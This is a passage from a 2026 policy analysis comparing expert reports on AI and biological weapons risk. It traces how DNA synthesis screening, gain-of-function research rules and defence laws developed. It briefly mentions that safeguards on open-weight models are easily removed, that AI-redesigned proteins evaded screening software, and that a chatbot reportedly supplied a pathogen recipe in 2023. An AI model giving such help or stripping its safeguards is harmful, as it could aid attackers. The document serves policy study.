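| NSCEB, 2025 | – | New designs may escape lists of known dangers | China and other states | – | One body to enforce DNA screening | More data, with access set by sensitivity |
| CSIS, 2025 | Close to helping novices | Limited, but improving fast | Individuals with little training | Weakening for a century | Federal tests; AI-based DNA screening | Users can undo safeguards on open models |
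| CLTR and RAND Europe, 2025 | – | 13 of 57 leading tools need attention first | – | – | Testing the highest-scoring tools | Cannot be reversed |
| OPCW working group, 2026 | – | Chemistry software can replace some expertise | – | Three of four traditional barriers | Safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily | Watch products that anyone can use unchecked |

Only NTI, CNAS and CSIS judged both chatbots and biological tools, so most pairs of reports have no contradictory findings about AI to reconcile.

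### The common ground

NTI, CNAS, CSIS, Johns Hopkins, the National Academies and the congressional commission all saw value in screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they differed in how strongly they supported it. NTI wanted governments to require screening by law, and the commission wanted a single body to enforce it. The National Academies committee was the most cautious. It called screening an important checkpoint for anyone who uses a synthesis company, but it did not call for compulsory screening, and none of its seven recommendations is about screening. In a separate conclusion, it asked for more research on screening methods and on how they might affect pandemic preparedness.

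Support for continued testing of AI is almost as wide. CSIS wanted federal testers to examine the best biological tools, and Johns Hopkins wanted thresholds set before a model is trained. The congressional commission said very little about testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Several wanted testers to publish their general findings and share sensitive details through protected channels.

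Defensive uses of AI, such as faster vaccine design and disease surveillance, face the least opposition, since they also help against natural outbreaks. CSET made the related point in December 2024 that pathogens and toxins can already do harm without AI, so governments need measures that work whatever the source.

The reports agree mostly on aims. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected the proposals in earlier reports and judged that practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats were still underdeveloped.

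### Four reports from the summer of 2026

Four later American reports give some idea of which way opinion has moved. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth priority in the defensive technology programme of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former senior policymakers. The report followed a public meeting on June 4. In *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists on June 29, Sam Weiss Evans argued for a single federal biosecurity agency.

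The other two appeared on August 18. One was the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026). The other was *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, in which, as RAND (2026) summarised it, Steph Guerra and colleagues proposed nine measures:

- three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools
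- one that expands the screening of customers and of the materials they order
- three that deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and rapid response
- two that detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments

The argument for layers is partly arithmetic. If four independent layers each stopped half of all attempts, only about 6 per cent would get past them all. Real layers aren't independent, because a group with the money and skill to get around one can probably get around several. Guerra and colleagues allowed for this by matching defences to attackers. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, while the cost of an attack or the chance of being caught is more likely to deter a state programme. On this view, CSIS's concern about amateurs and the congressional commission's concern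 about states call for different measures, and a government can adopt both. An apocalyptic cult may not care about being caught, however, so deterrence may not stop it.

These four reports are not independent of one another. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list among their core advisers Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, and Ernest Moniz, who led NTI for years. RAND and NTI had run a workshop together in Paris in 2025, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. The Federation of American Scientists had endorsed all the congressional commission's recommendations before building on one of them.

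### Chatbots or design tools

Much of this disagreement arises because most of the bodies assessed only language models or only design tools. The rest arises because the groups had different threats in mind. At the Federation's 2025 meeting, some participants stressed that language models could help a wider range of people, while others stressed that design tools could let skilled people do more than they can now.

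By 2026 fewer groups were choosing between chatbots and biological tools. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra described three kinds of danger: AI that helps someone acquire a weapon, AI that helps them get around biosecurity controls, and AI that produces designs not found in nature. Chatbots and biological tools can both contribute to these dangers. The Belfer Center likewise wanted rules that apply to AI models and automated laboratories both separately and together. The change is sensible because language models have begun to operate biological tools.

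The choice of threat still matters a great deal. RAND's 2026 strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra put confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so if scale means deaths, the threshold is around 70 million. Guerra's main precedent, the 1918 influenza, killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people and might not qualify. The threshold is also 700 times the death toll in the forecasting study that put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, so that probability does not apply to RAND's scenario. Redesigned toxins, which the National Academies committee chose to include, fall far below the threshold.

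### Whether laboratory skill still protects

The reports' dates explain their differences here more than their scope does. In August 2024, CNAS could reasonably describe AI's effect as marginal. CSIS was less reassured a year later, after the companies had revised their own assessments. RAND's position has moved furthest. It reported no measurable change in the risk in 2024, but in August 2026 Guerra said that AI "is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers" to an attack.

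Not all of this change in tone reflects new evidence. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a RAND commentary from February 2026, opens with Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carrying test tubes into a White House office building. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. But this happened in 2023, the same year RAND ran the experiment that found no benefit. The demonstration was alarming, but Casagrande was an expert, and nobody assembled the ingredients.

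The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". As evidence, it described trials, without citing a source, in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a leading AI model. It did not mention the Active Site trial, in which novices with LLMs did no better at completing the central laboratory tasks than those without them. The Commission's evidence covers only planning, not the later work at issue in the argument over tacit knowledge.

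Guerra was more measured in interviews. She told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an October interview, she said that getting information out of a model is one small step in a long process, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

The need for laboratory skill probably still stops most novices, although the best evidence for this comes from models more than a year old. It was never much protection against a state or a trained biologist who wants to do harm. Some of the dispute therefore disappears once each side says whom it is worried about. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about novices, which a larger trial could settle.

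### Restricting models and data, or expanding them

The reports disagreed about data more over values than over facts. The National Academies committee and the congressional commission wanted the government to create much more biological data for AI, while the Johns Hopkins researchers wanted to keep the most dangerous fraction of such data out of general use. All three accepted that good data make better models. They differed over how much openness to give up to avoid a harm that might never occur, which better measurements of AI won't settle.

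Some of the divergence also came from differences in remit. The National Academies committee and the congressional commission shared a member, who writes The Connected Ideas Project, but only the committee treated data on viral virulence as a warning sign. The commission also had to promote biotechnology, and it planned its data network mainly for that purpose.

Opinion has since moved towards tiered access to data. The Belfer Center wanted a federal office to oversee biological data and restrict access to high-risk datasets, and a new public-private institute to develop advanced biological AI. Guerra similarly favoured large projects to generate data for curing diseases, with the most easily misused datasets reserved for legitimate scientists. She described the aim as "managed access and not blanket prohibitions" and pointed to human genome data, which researchers already share under privacy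 controls. This leaves open who counts as a legitimate scientist, but that is a much smaller disagreement than whether data should be open or closed.

The reports agree less about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Guerra's team tested several and found them about as capable as the leading closed models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Yet she called such models a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support open research and let organisations run AI without relying on another company. Ideally, she would like a safeguard that users can't remove, but she was unsure whether anyone will ever build one.

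Testing before release would help, but few developers of open models test in a way that suits open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none. Outsiders therefore often have little basis for judging whether these models are dangerous. The standards are the researchers' own, so failing to meet them doesn't mean that a model is dangerous.

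The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wanted the United States to invest in facilities for testing open-weight and specialised biological models before release, but it did not say what should happen to a model that fails. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model later, but the only dependable remedy for an open-weight model is to withhold it or release a weaker version.

### Voluntary or binding rules

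Some bodies recommended voluntary measures because they had no power to propose anything else. The OPCW can't give orders to software companies, and NTI's managed-access system is advice to developers. CLTR thought the risks were not yet understood well enough for regulation. The congressional commission's reason was closer to a value judgment. It worried about burdens on researchers and wanted enforcement for DNA suppliers but not for AI developers.

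In 2026 the Belfer Center went further than any of them by calling for a federal framework that would require developers of high-risk systems to test them before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Companies that arranged independent audits and thorough testing could receive tax credits, an advantage in government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. The center accepted that regulation has costs but argued that safety also benefits the industry.

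The framework would cover systems above "defined compute and biological capability thresholds". If this means a system must exceed both, the framework might not cover a small biological tool trained on hazardous data. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rules to systems that exceed either threshold, or by setting a separate compute threshold for biological models.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense noted that no federal framework requires developers to assess biological risk before release, which suggests it is dissatisfied with voluntary testing. But the measures it lists are all investments, so it doesn't appear to support a particular law.

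Evans, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, focused more on who would enforce the rules than on any single rule. He argued that American agencies wait for something to go wrong, fix the problem, and assign the new duty to whichever office is convenient. He also argued that they notice only the problems their existing tools can address, which he compared to searching under a streetlight because the light is there. He wrote that with a single agency, DNA screening would have taken 18 months to introduce instead of two decades.

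The diagnosis is persuasive, but the 18-month figure is a guess, and a new agency can be slow too. Evans also overstated the congressional commission's position when he wrote that it had unanimously recommended a consolidated body, which the commission had offered only as "one solution".

The Belfer Center's plan would not satisfy Evans either. It suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test AI, a new office handle biological data, and a team in the health department coordinate biosecurity. Each would probably know its own subject well, but Evans blames this kind of divided responsibility for the present gaps.

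Binding American rules would also apply only in the United States, and Guerra and colleagues found that several of their nine measures become less effective if the country acts alone. Like the congressional commission, the Belfer Center wanted the government to reduce its dependence on Chinese suppliers. But it also proposed a structured dialogue with China on the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on past talks about nuclear terrorism. The commission's 49 recommendations include no such dialogue.

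## Recommendations on DNA synthesis screening and their path into policy

Screening of synthetic DNA orders drew more support from the expert bodies than almost any other safeguard, and the US government has since made it a condition of federal research funding. A claim that one of the reports influenced this requirement should pass four tests: the requirement's text matches what the report recommended, the report appeared early enough to affect it, officials cited the report, and no earlier source explains the requirement just as well.

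The last test rules out the most claims, because expert bodies often recommend things that other people proposed years before. The citation test is the least reliable, since officials can use a report without mentioning it, or mention one to support a decision already made. None of the four tests can detect private conversations. NTI's interviewees in 2023 included a White House biosecurity official, so ideas may have passed in either direction before NTI published anything.

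### From order to shipment

Screening software compares an order with known sequences of concern one stretch at a time. Under the 2024 federal rules, each stretch was 200 nucleotides (the chemical "letters" of DNA) long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If a stretch matches, an expert reviews the result before the supplier questions the customer. The supplier then fills or refuses the order, reports anything suspicious and keeps a record.

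Screening shorter stretches of DNA lets the software catch smaller pieces of a dangerous sequence, but it also produces more false alarms, each of which a person has to examine. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that this labour has become a larger share of costs as DNA has become cheaper.

Expert bodies with very different concerns could all support screening because it works the same way whether a design came from a chatbot, a biological tool or a journal article. It also costs AI developers almost nothing. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, which may help explain why AI companies like screening.

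Many suppliers support mandatory screening too. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive in the synthetic DNA business, says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the sale. A rule that binds every company would remove that advantage.

### Early proposals and voluntary guidance

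In 2002, scientists made a working virus from synthetic DNA without starting from a live virus. Two years later the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers screen every order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter, using an invented company name, had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, recommended that the government require common standards for screening and tie federal funding to the use of suppliers that comply. According to Epstein and colleagues, officials formed a working group in response, and the group chose voluntary guidance because it would be easier to update than a law and would not need a regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidance in October 2010.

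The 2010 guidance is the clearest case in this history of a report influencing policy. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, also traces the guidance to the board's report. Church had the basic idea first, but officials acted on the board's report. They followed its advice on guidance but did not take up its advice on funding for 17 years.

Others repeated the advice on funding. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily. It added that a purchasing rule for federally funded scientists would give the rest a strong reason to do the same. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, later a member of the 2025 National Academies committee, had welcomed the 2010 guidance and argued against anything stricter. By 2021 she was testifying for a Maryland bill, which failed, that would have required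 suppliers to be certified. She changed her position before ChatGPT was released and before any of the reports on AI were published.

The technical details also took shape early. The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA and was designed to detect dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. When the health department asked for comments in 2020, many respondents wanted to lower this threshold to 40 or 50. A draft in April 2022 set the general threshold at 50, and the final version of October 2023 kept it. It also advised makers of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to build screening into their products.

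### The 2024 framework

Executive Order 14110 adopted the 2006 proposal on funding. It directed the White House science office to write a screening framework, and directed agencies to fund only researchers who bought from suppliers that followed it. An official explanation of the order, quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*, described the funding condition as a way to "manage risks potentially made worse by AI".

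The science office published the framework on April 29, 2024, and revised it that September. From April 26, 2025, suppliers to federally funded scientists would have to screen orders, check customers who wanted sequences of concern or benchtop machines, report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years. The screening length would fall from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026.

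Suppliers would certify their own compliance. The order had asked NIST, the federal standards institute, to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test screening systems. Epstein and colleagues report that neither agency had done so by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The framework resembles what Carter and colleagues had proposed for NTI, although they wanted screening required by law. But their report came out in the same month as the executive order, which set the framework's main features. The congressional commission's paper on gene synthesis came out later, in April 2024.

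*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. The list includes letters, announcements and two of the commission's own publications, so it is a better measure of attention than of rules. Six of the 18 predate both NTI's report and the executive order, including an October 2022 letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo asked the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI.

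Officials cited AI as a reason to act, and the reports may have helped sustain that concern afterwards. Mehta and Hopkins use a theory from political science that fits this well, in which policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide. Here, AI added urgency to a problem for which a solution had been available since 2006.

### An order to start again

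On May 5, 2025, nine days after the funding condition was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement. The order also aimed to cover research that receives no federal money, an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

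The congressional commission called for enforced screening on April 8, barely early enough to have influenced the policy, and both texts include enforcement. This is weak evidence of influence, because the advisory board had already asked for mandatory standards in 2006, suppliers also wanted enforceable standards, and the commission's call was part of a report with 49 recommendations. The call may have encouraged officials who already favored enforcement.

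The 90 days passed without a replacement. On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's ASPR told visitors to expect a new framework. Specialists disagreed about whether the old one still applied, so a small supplier would have had trouble finding out which rules to follow. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the order had canceled the old framework's requirements. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned on October 2 that the stricter second stage would begin on October 13, and that the guidance companies needed for it was not yet available.

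### The policy of November 2026

The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in phases over 340 days and applies in full from October 2027. The fullest public explanation is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. According to NTI, the main rules are these:

- **Purchasing.** Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
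- **Screening.** Suppliers must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides with a screening system that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Benchtop machines.** A machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Limited offline use is possible under conditions that NIST has checked.
- **Reporting.** The screening systems report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve.
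- **Testing.** NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and sends in testers who play the part of an attacker.
- **Penalties.** A violator can lose funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also brings in the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

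The 2024 framework already contained a purchasing requirement, although 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, describes the new one as the first. The larger change is that the government will now test whether suppliers do what they claim. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Most of the policy's features have a long history.

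| Feature of NSTM-6 | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Federal money tied to compliant suppliers | Advisory board, December 2006 |
| Records kept for eight years | Industry protocol of 2009; federal guidance of 2010 |
| Screening from 50 nucleotides | Comments to the health department in 2020; draft guidance of April 2022 |
| Screening built into benchtop machines | Federal guidance of October 2023 |
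| NIST standards and adversarial tests | Executive Order 14110, which gave the tests to Homeland Security |
| Stronger enforcement | Executive Order 14292, May 2025 |

Only the last item is recent enough for the 2025 reports to have shaped it. The National Academies committee made no recommendation on screening, so none of these features can be credited to it. RAND's nine measures of August 2026 included wider screening, but by then the replacement was already a year overdue. The reports therefore seem to have had little influence on the details. They may have had more influence on whether a new administration replaced the framework at all. The administration's AI Action Plan did call for screening, but nothing public shows which arguments persuaded it.

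### Gaps in the policy

The policy's largest gap concerns private buyers. A company or individual who takes no federal money can still buy from an uncertified supplier, and NTI notes that certified suppliers are not required to screen their private customers. The policy encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce this.

A screening rule tied to federal funding could still influence most of the market. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate by Rocco Casagrande, the former weapons inspector, that about 75 per cent of American life sciences research is federally funded, and many suppliers may find it simpler to treat every customer alike. But the share of research covered overstates the reduction in risk, because an attacker can choose a supplier that does not screen.

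Dangerous orders could still get through even if suppliers met the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets the targets at more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those would catch a particular order, a supplier picked at random would have a 72 per cent chance of catching it. Someone who approached three suppliers would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that let the order through, but also a 98 per cent chance of alerting at least one. The response to a refused order therefore matters a great deal, and the new reporting rules may prove as useful as the screening itself.

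According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also pointed out that the policy does not cover sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides, which can be joined into longer ones. The health department knew about this problem in 2023, when it advised suppliers to consider whether separate orders could be combined. Joining the pieces takes skill, and turning the result into a working pathogen takes more, so the gap is less useful to a novice than to a trained biologist.

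Gronvall was concerned about older benchtop machines because the rules apply only to new ones. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to offer trade-ins or buy back machines already in laboratories. She also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any, and she wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

NIST's budget is harder to defend because its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time for all the work. NIST has already spent several years developing benchmarks for screening tools. But if it falls behind, suppliers will have no verified systems to use, and the scheme could return towards self-certification.

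The list of known sequences is also a weakness. AI-redesigned proteins have exposed flaws in screening software, and companies issued fixes before the research was published, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI design tools.

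Some critics worry instead that the rules will do too much, because large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and might come to favour rules that keep competitors out. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, replies that several good screening tools are free. Free tools reduce software costs, but suppliers still have to pay staff to investigate each alarm.

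### Two bills and an open letter

A future president could rewrite NSTM-6, so its supporters want a law. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, regardless of who is paying. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would also require the government to review its scattered biosecurity powers and begin streamlining them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests.

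Of all the American measures, this bill is the most likely to have drawn on one of the reports. The congressional commission, which reported nine months earlier, also wanted Commerce to enforce screening and to bring scattered responsibilities together. However, neither sponsor sat on the commission, and the idea of compulsory screening goes back to 2006. Mehta and Hopkins see the bill as an attempt to match Executive Order 14292. The commission plausibly influenced the choice of department and the review of powers, but the case that it influenced the screening requirement itself is weak.

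The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk describes a House bill by August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, probably the same one, as narrower than the Senate's. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The merged law would cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, give Commerce a year to write binding rules, and have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

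In an open letter published on June 3, 2026, scientists, former officials, technology executives and some DNA suppliers asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. They argued that AI may erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of reach. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

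The letter preceded NSTM-6 by five months, but the White House had been due to issue that policy since August 2025, so the letter at most sped it up. The signatories asked for a law covering everyone, which Congress has not passed. Their agreement is impressive given how often they disagree, though AI executives can more easily support a rule that other companies will have to carry out.

### Britain, the European Union and the rest of the market

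Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The American guidance of 2023, which it resembles, is a better explanation for its content than any of the reports. One difference is that, under the British guidance, suppliers should ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months.

The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by any business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The proposal is closer than NSTM-6 to the legal requirement that Carter and colleagues wanted. Mehta and Hopkins, however, attribute the spread of such measures to informal networks of officials and to the size of each market.

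American rules also affect foreign suppliers, which will have to qualify if they want federally funded customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and they suggest that American requirements could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That seems too high for NSTM-6, because they count purchases by pharmaceutical companies, and NSTM-6 exempts private buyers.

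Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. About 34 per cent of suppliers are in China, which has no national screening policy, although BGI and some other large Chinese companies belong to the industry's screening consortium. ChinaTalk recommends that the US and China discuss screening in their AI talks, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

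## Recommendations on model testing, research oversight and data: what was adopted

The screening policy of November 2026 will subject DNA suppliers to federal tests, but developers of AI models face no comparable requirement. By late November 2026 the White House had rewritten its rules on dangerous laboratory research, and Congress had passed several of the congressional commission's proposals, mostly for the armed forces. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI, in biology or in general.

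### Testing AI models

The National Academies committee addressed its if-then strategy to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 two months before the report came out, ending the order's testing requirement for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Despite both changes, the Defense Department could still carry out its part of the strategy, since it could choose benchmarks and thresholds without an executive order.

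The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, in the lead on testing AI models for biological dangers, a new role for CAISI. The plan warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. But testing finished models is only part of the if-then strategy, which also covers data, and CAISI may not test academic tools because of its commercial focus.

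The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 review of federal action mentions no if-then plan for biological tools. The review is short, and the Defense Department could have a secret plan, but that would be less useful because scientists would not know which datasets call for an assessment before release. The review does mention a NIST project on DNA screening that also looks for ways to reduce the risks from AI design tools.

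Parts of the committee's idea appear in defence legislation, some of it older than the report. In May 2024 a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) would have told the Defense Department to plan a secure computing environment for testing AI models trained on biological data. The committee suggested a similar sandbox ten months later. Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal 2025 act requires the department's reviews of its biological defences to identify how it deals with attacks that use emerging AI, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1069 ("Biodefense posture reviews")*). The fiscal 2026 act created a team to assess the AI models the department uses, according to Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, but the team covers AI in general.

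The closest match is still only a proposal. According to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), section 1654 of the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the defence department to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and bar it from buying models that are inconsistent with the framework. This could influence large AI companies that want military contracts. It would have little effect on free design tools from universities, the kind the National Academies committee studied, because the department doesn't need to buy them.

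Testing therefore remains voluntary. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to people who find a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a public agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposal would restore and extend what the revoked order required.

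The National Academies report offers some support for officials who oppose controls on biological tools. The committee thought that building guardrails into design software and recording who uses it might be impractical and might not deter sophisticated attackers. It also warned that checks on users produce false alarms that can delay legitimate research.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous research

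On July 20, 2026, the White House replaced the federal rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. To meet the definition, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example by overwhelming hospitals. The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those Pannu and colleagues used for their list of AI capabilities.

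Research that might produce such an outcome can still receive money after a review:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a panel at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a plan that changes the experiments to avoid the dangerous outcome.
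3. A single national review body examines the plan, within 90 days if practicable, and advises the agency.
4. If the agency funds the work, the institution's panel checks it at least once a year. A scientist whose research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists answered no. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

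The first step depends on whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". AI design tools complicate this judgement because they propose many variants at once. If a model suggests 100 variants of a virus, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being able to infect a new species, the chance that at least one can do so is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent. The policy covers research projects rather than individual variants, so the scientist should assess the likelihood for the whole set.

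### Why work on a computer is mostly exempt

The policy applies when a scientist plans to make or modify a dangerous agent resulting from computer research. It does not prohibit work done only on a computer, including software that designs new forms of biological agents. For example, a federally funded team could train a model on viral genomes and use it to design a more contagious virus without losing its grant, but the policy would apply if the team then proposed to make the virus.

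The U.S. Government gives no reason for the exemption, but it may follow from the policy's definitions. The policy covers research with biological agents, meaning microorganisms, infectious material, their components and toxins, and this definition does not include a sequence in a file. The exemption also suits the administration's wider plans. According to Nextgov, the administration's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up research and has biotechnology among its priorities.

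The exemption is reasonable if the danger lies mainly in making the agent, as the National Academies committee argued for viruses. But the team in the example could publish the design, and someone without federal funding could then try to make the agent. Elsewhere, the policy includes this kind of harm, an information hazard, in its definition of serious consequences.

The exemption excludes only work that involves an "entity of concern", such as research in a country the government has listed. An American team that builds a harmless protein model with a laboratory in such a country could therefore lose its funding, while a team that designs human viruses on computers entirely within the United States would not.

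The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology. The policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project, although Nextgov calls it an oversight body. The policy also sets no deadline for the group to start and does not specify any data, capability or threshold that would lead to action. The group could draw up an if-then strategy, but the policy does not require one.

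The new system is not fully in place. The review body was due by October 18, 2026, and agencies' guidance to institutions by November 17. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their panels. Trump's May 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. If that takes until mid-January, the suspension could last 20 months.

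The expert reports explain little of this policy, and the long argument over gain-of-function research and the origins of COVID-19 explains it better. The congressional commission had complained about overlapping reviews, which a single national review body partly addresses. But the commission also disliked moratoriums, and the order behind the policy imposed one. The National Academies made no recommendation on research oversight, so the monitoring group is the only part of the policy that resembles anything their committee asked for.

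### What the commission got into law

Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions and New Opportunities* (2025). Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, counts 17 biotechnology provisions. They create a Biotechnology Management Office in the Defense Department and require a strategy that covers supply chains, training and war games. The commission had also wanted war games to feature biotechnology. The department must also report to Congress on what emerging biotechnologies mean for national security, according to the Association of American Universities' *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*.

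Section 245 is the closest match to the commission's call for AI-ready data. It requires the department to set rules by December 18, 2026, that make biological data from its research easier to use in AI models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245 ("Biological data for artificial intelligence")*, the rules must include measures of data quality, privacy protections, and several levels of cybersecurity and access control. The department can make exceptions for data that affect national security.

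The section covers only data from research that the department funds entirely. If the department paid $9.9 million of a $10 million project, the data would be exempt. Officials may consider how sensitive the data are, so they could put measurements of viral virulence under the strictest controls. But the section does not require them to, and the commission's own plan has the same gap.

There is strong evidence that the commission influenced this act. Its final report came out eight months before the act became law, and Congress added requirements that match its proposals. Representative Ro Khanna said the bill "includes many recommendations from the comprehensive report we published last spring", according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025). Khanna is a commissioner and the senior Democrat on a subcommittee that added four of the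 provisions. His statement therefore shows that some of the people who wrote the recommendations also helped write the law, but it is weaker evidence that the report persuaded anyone else.

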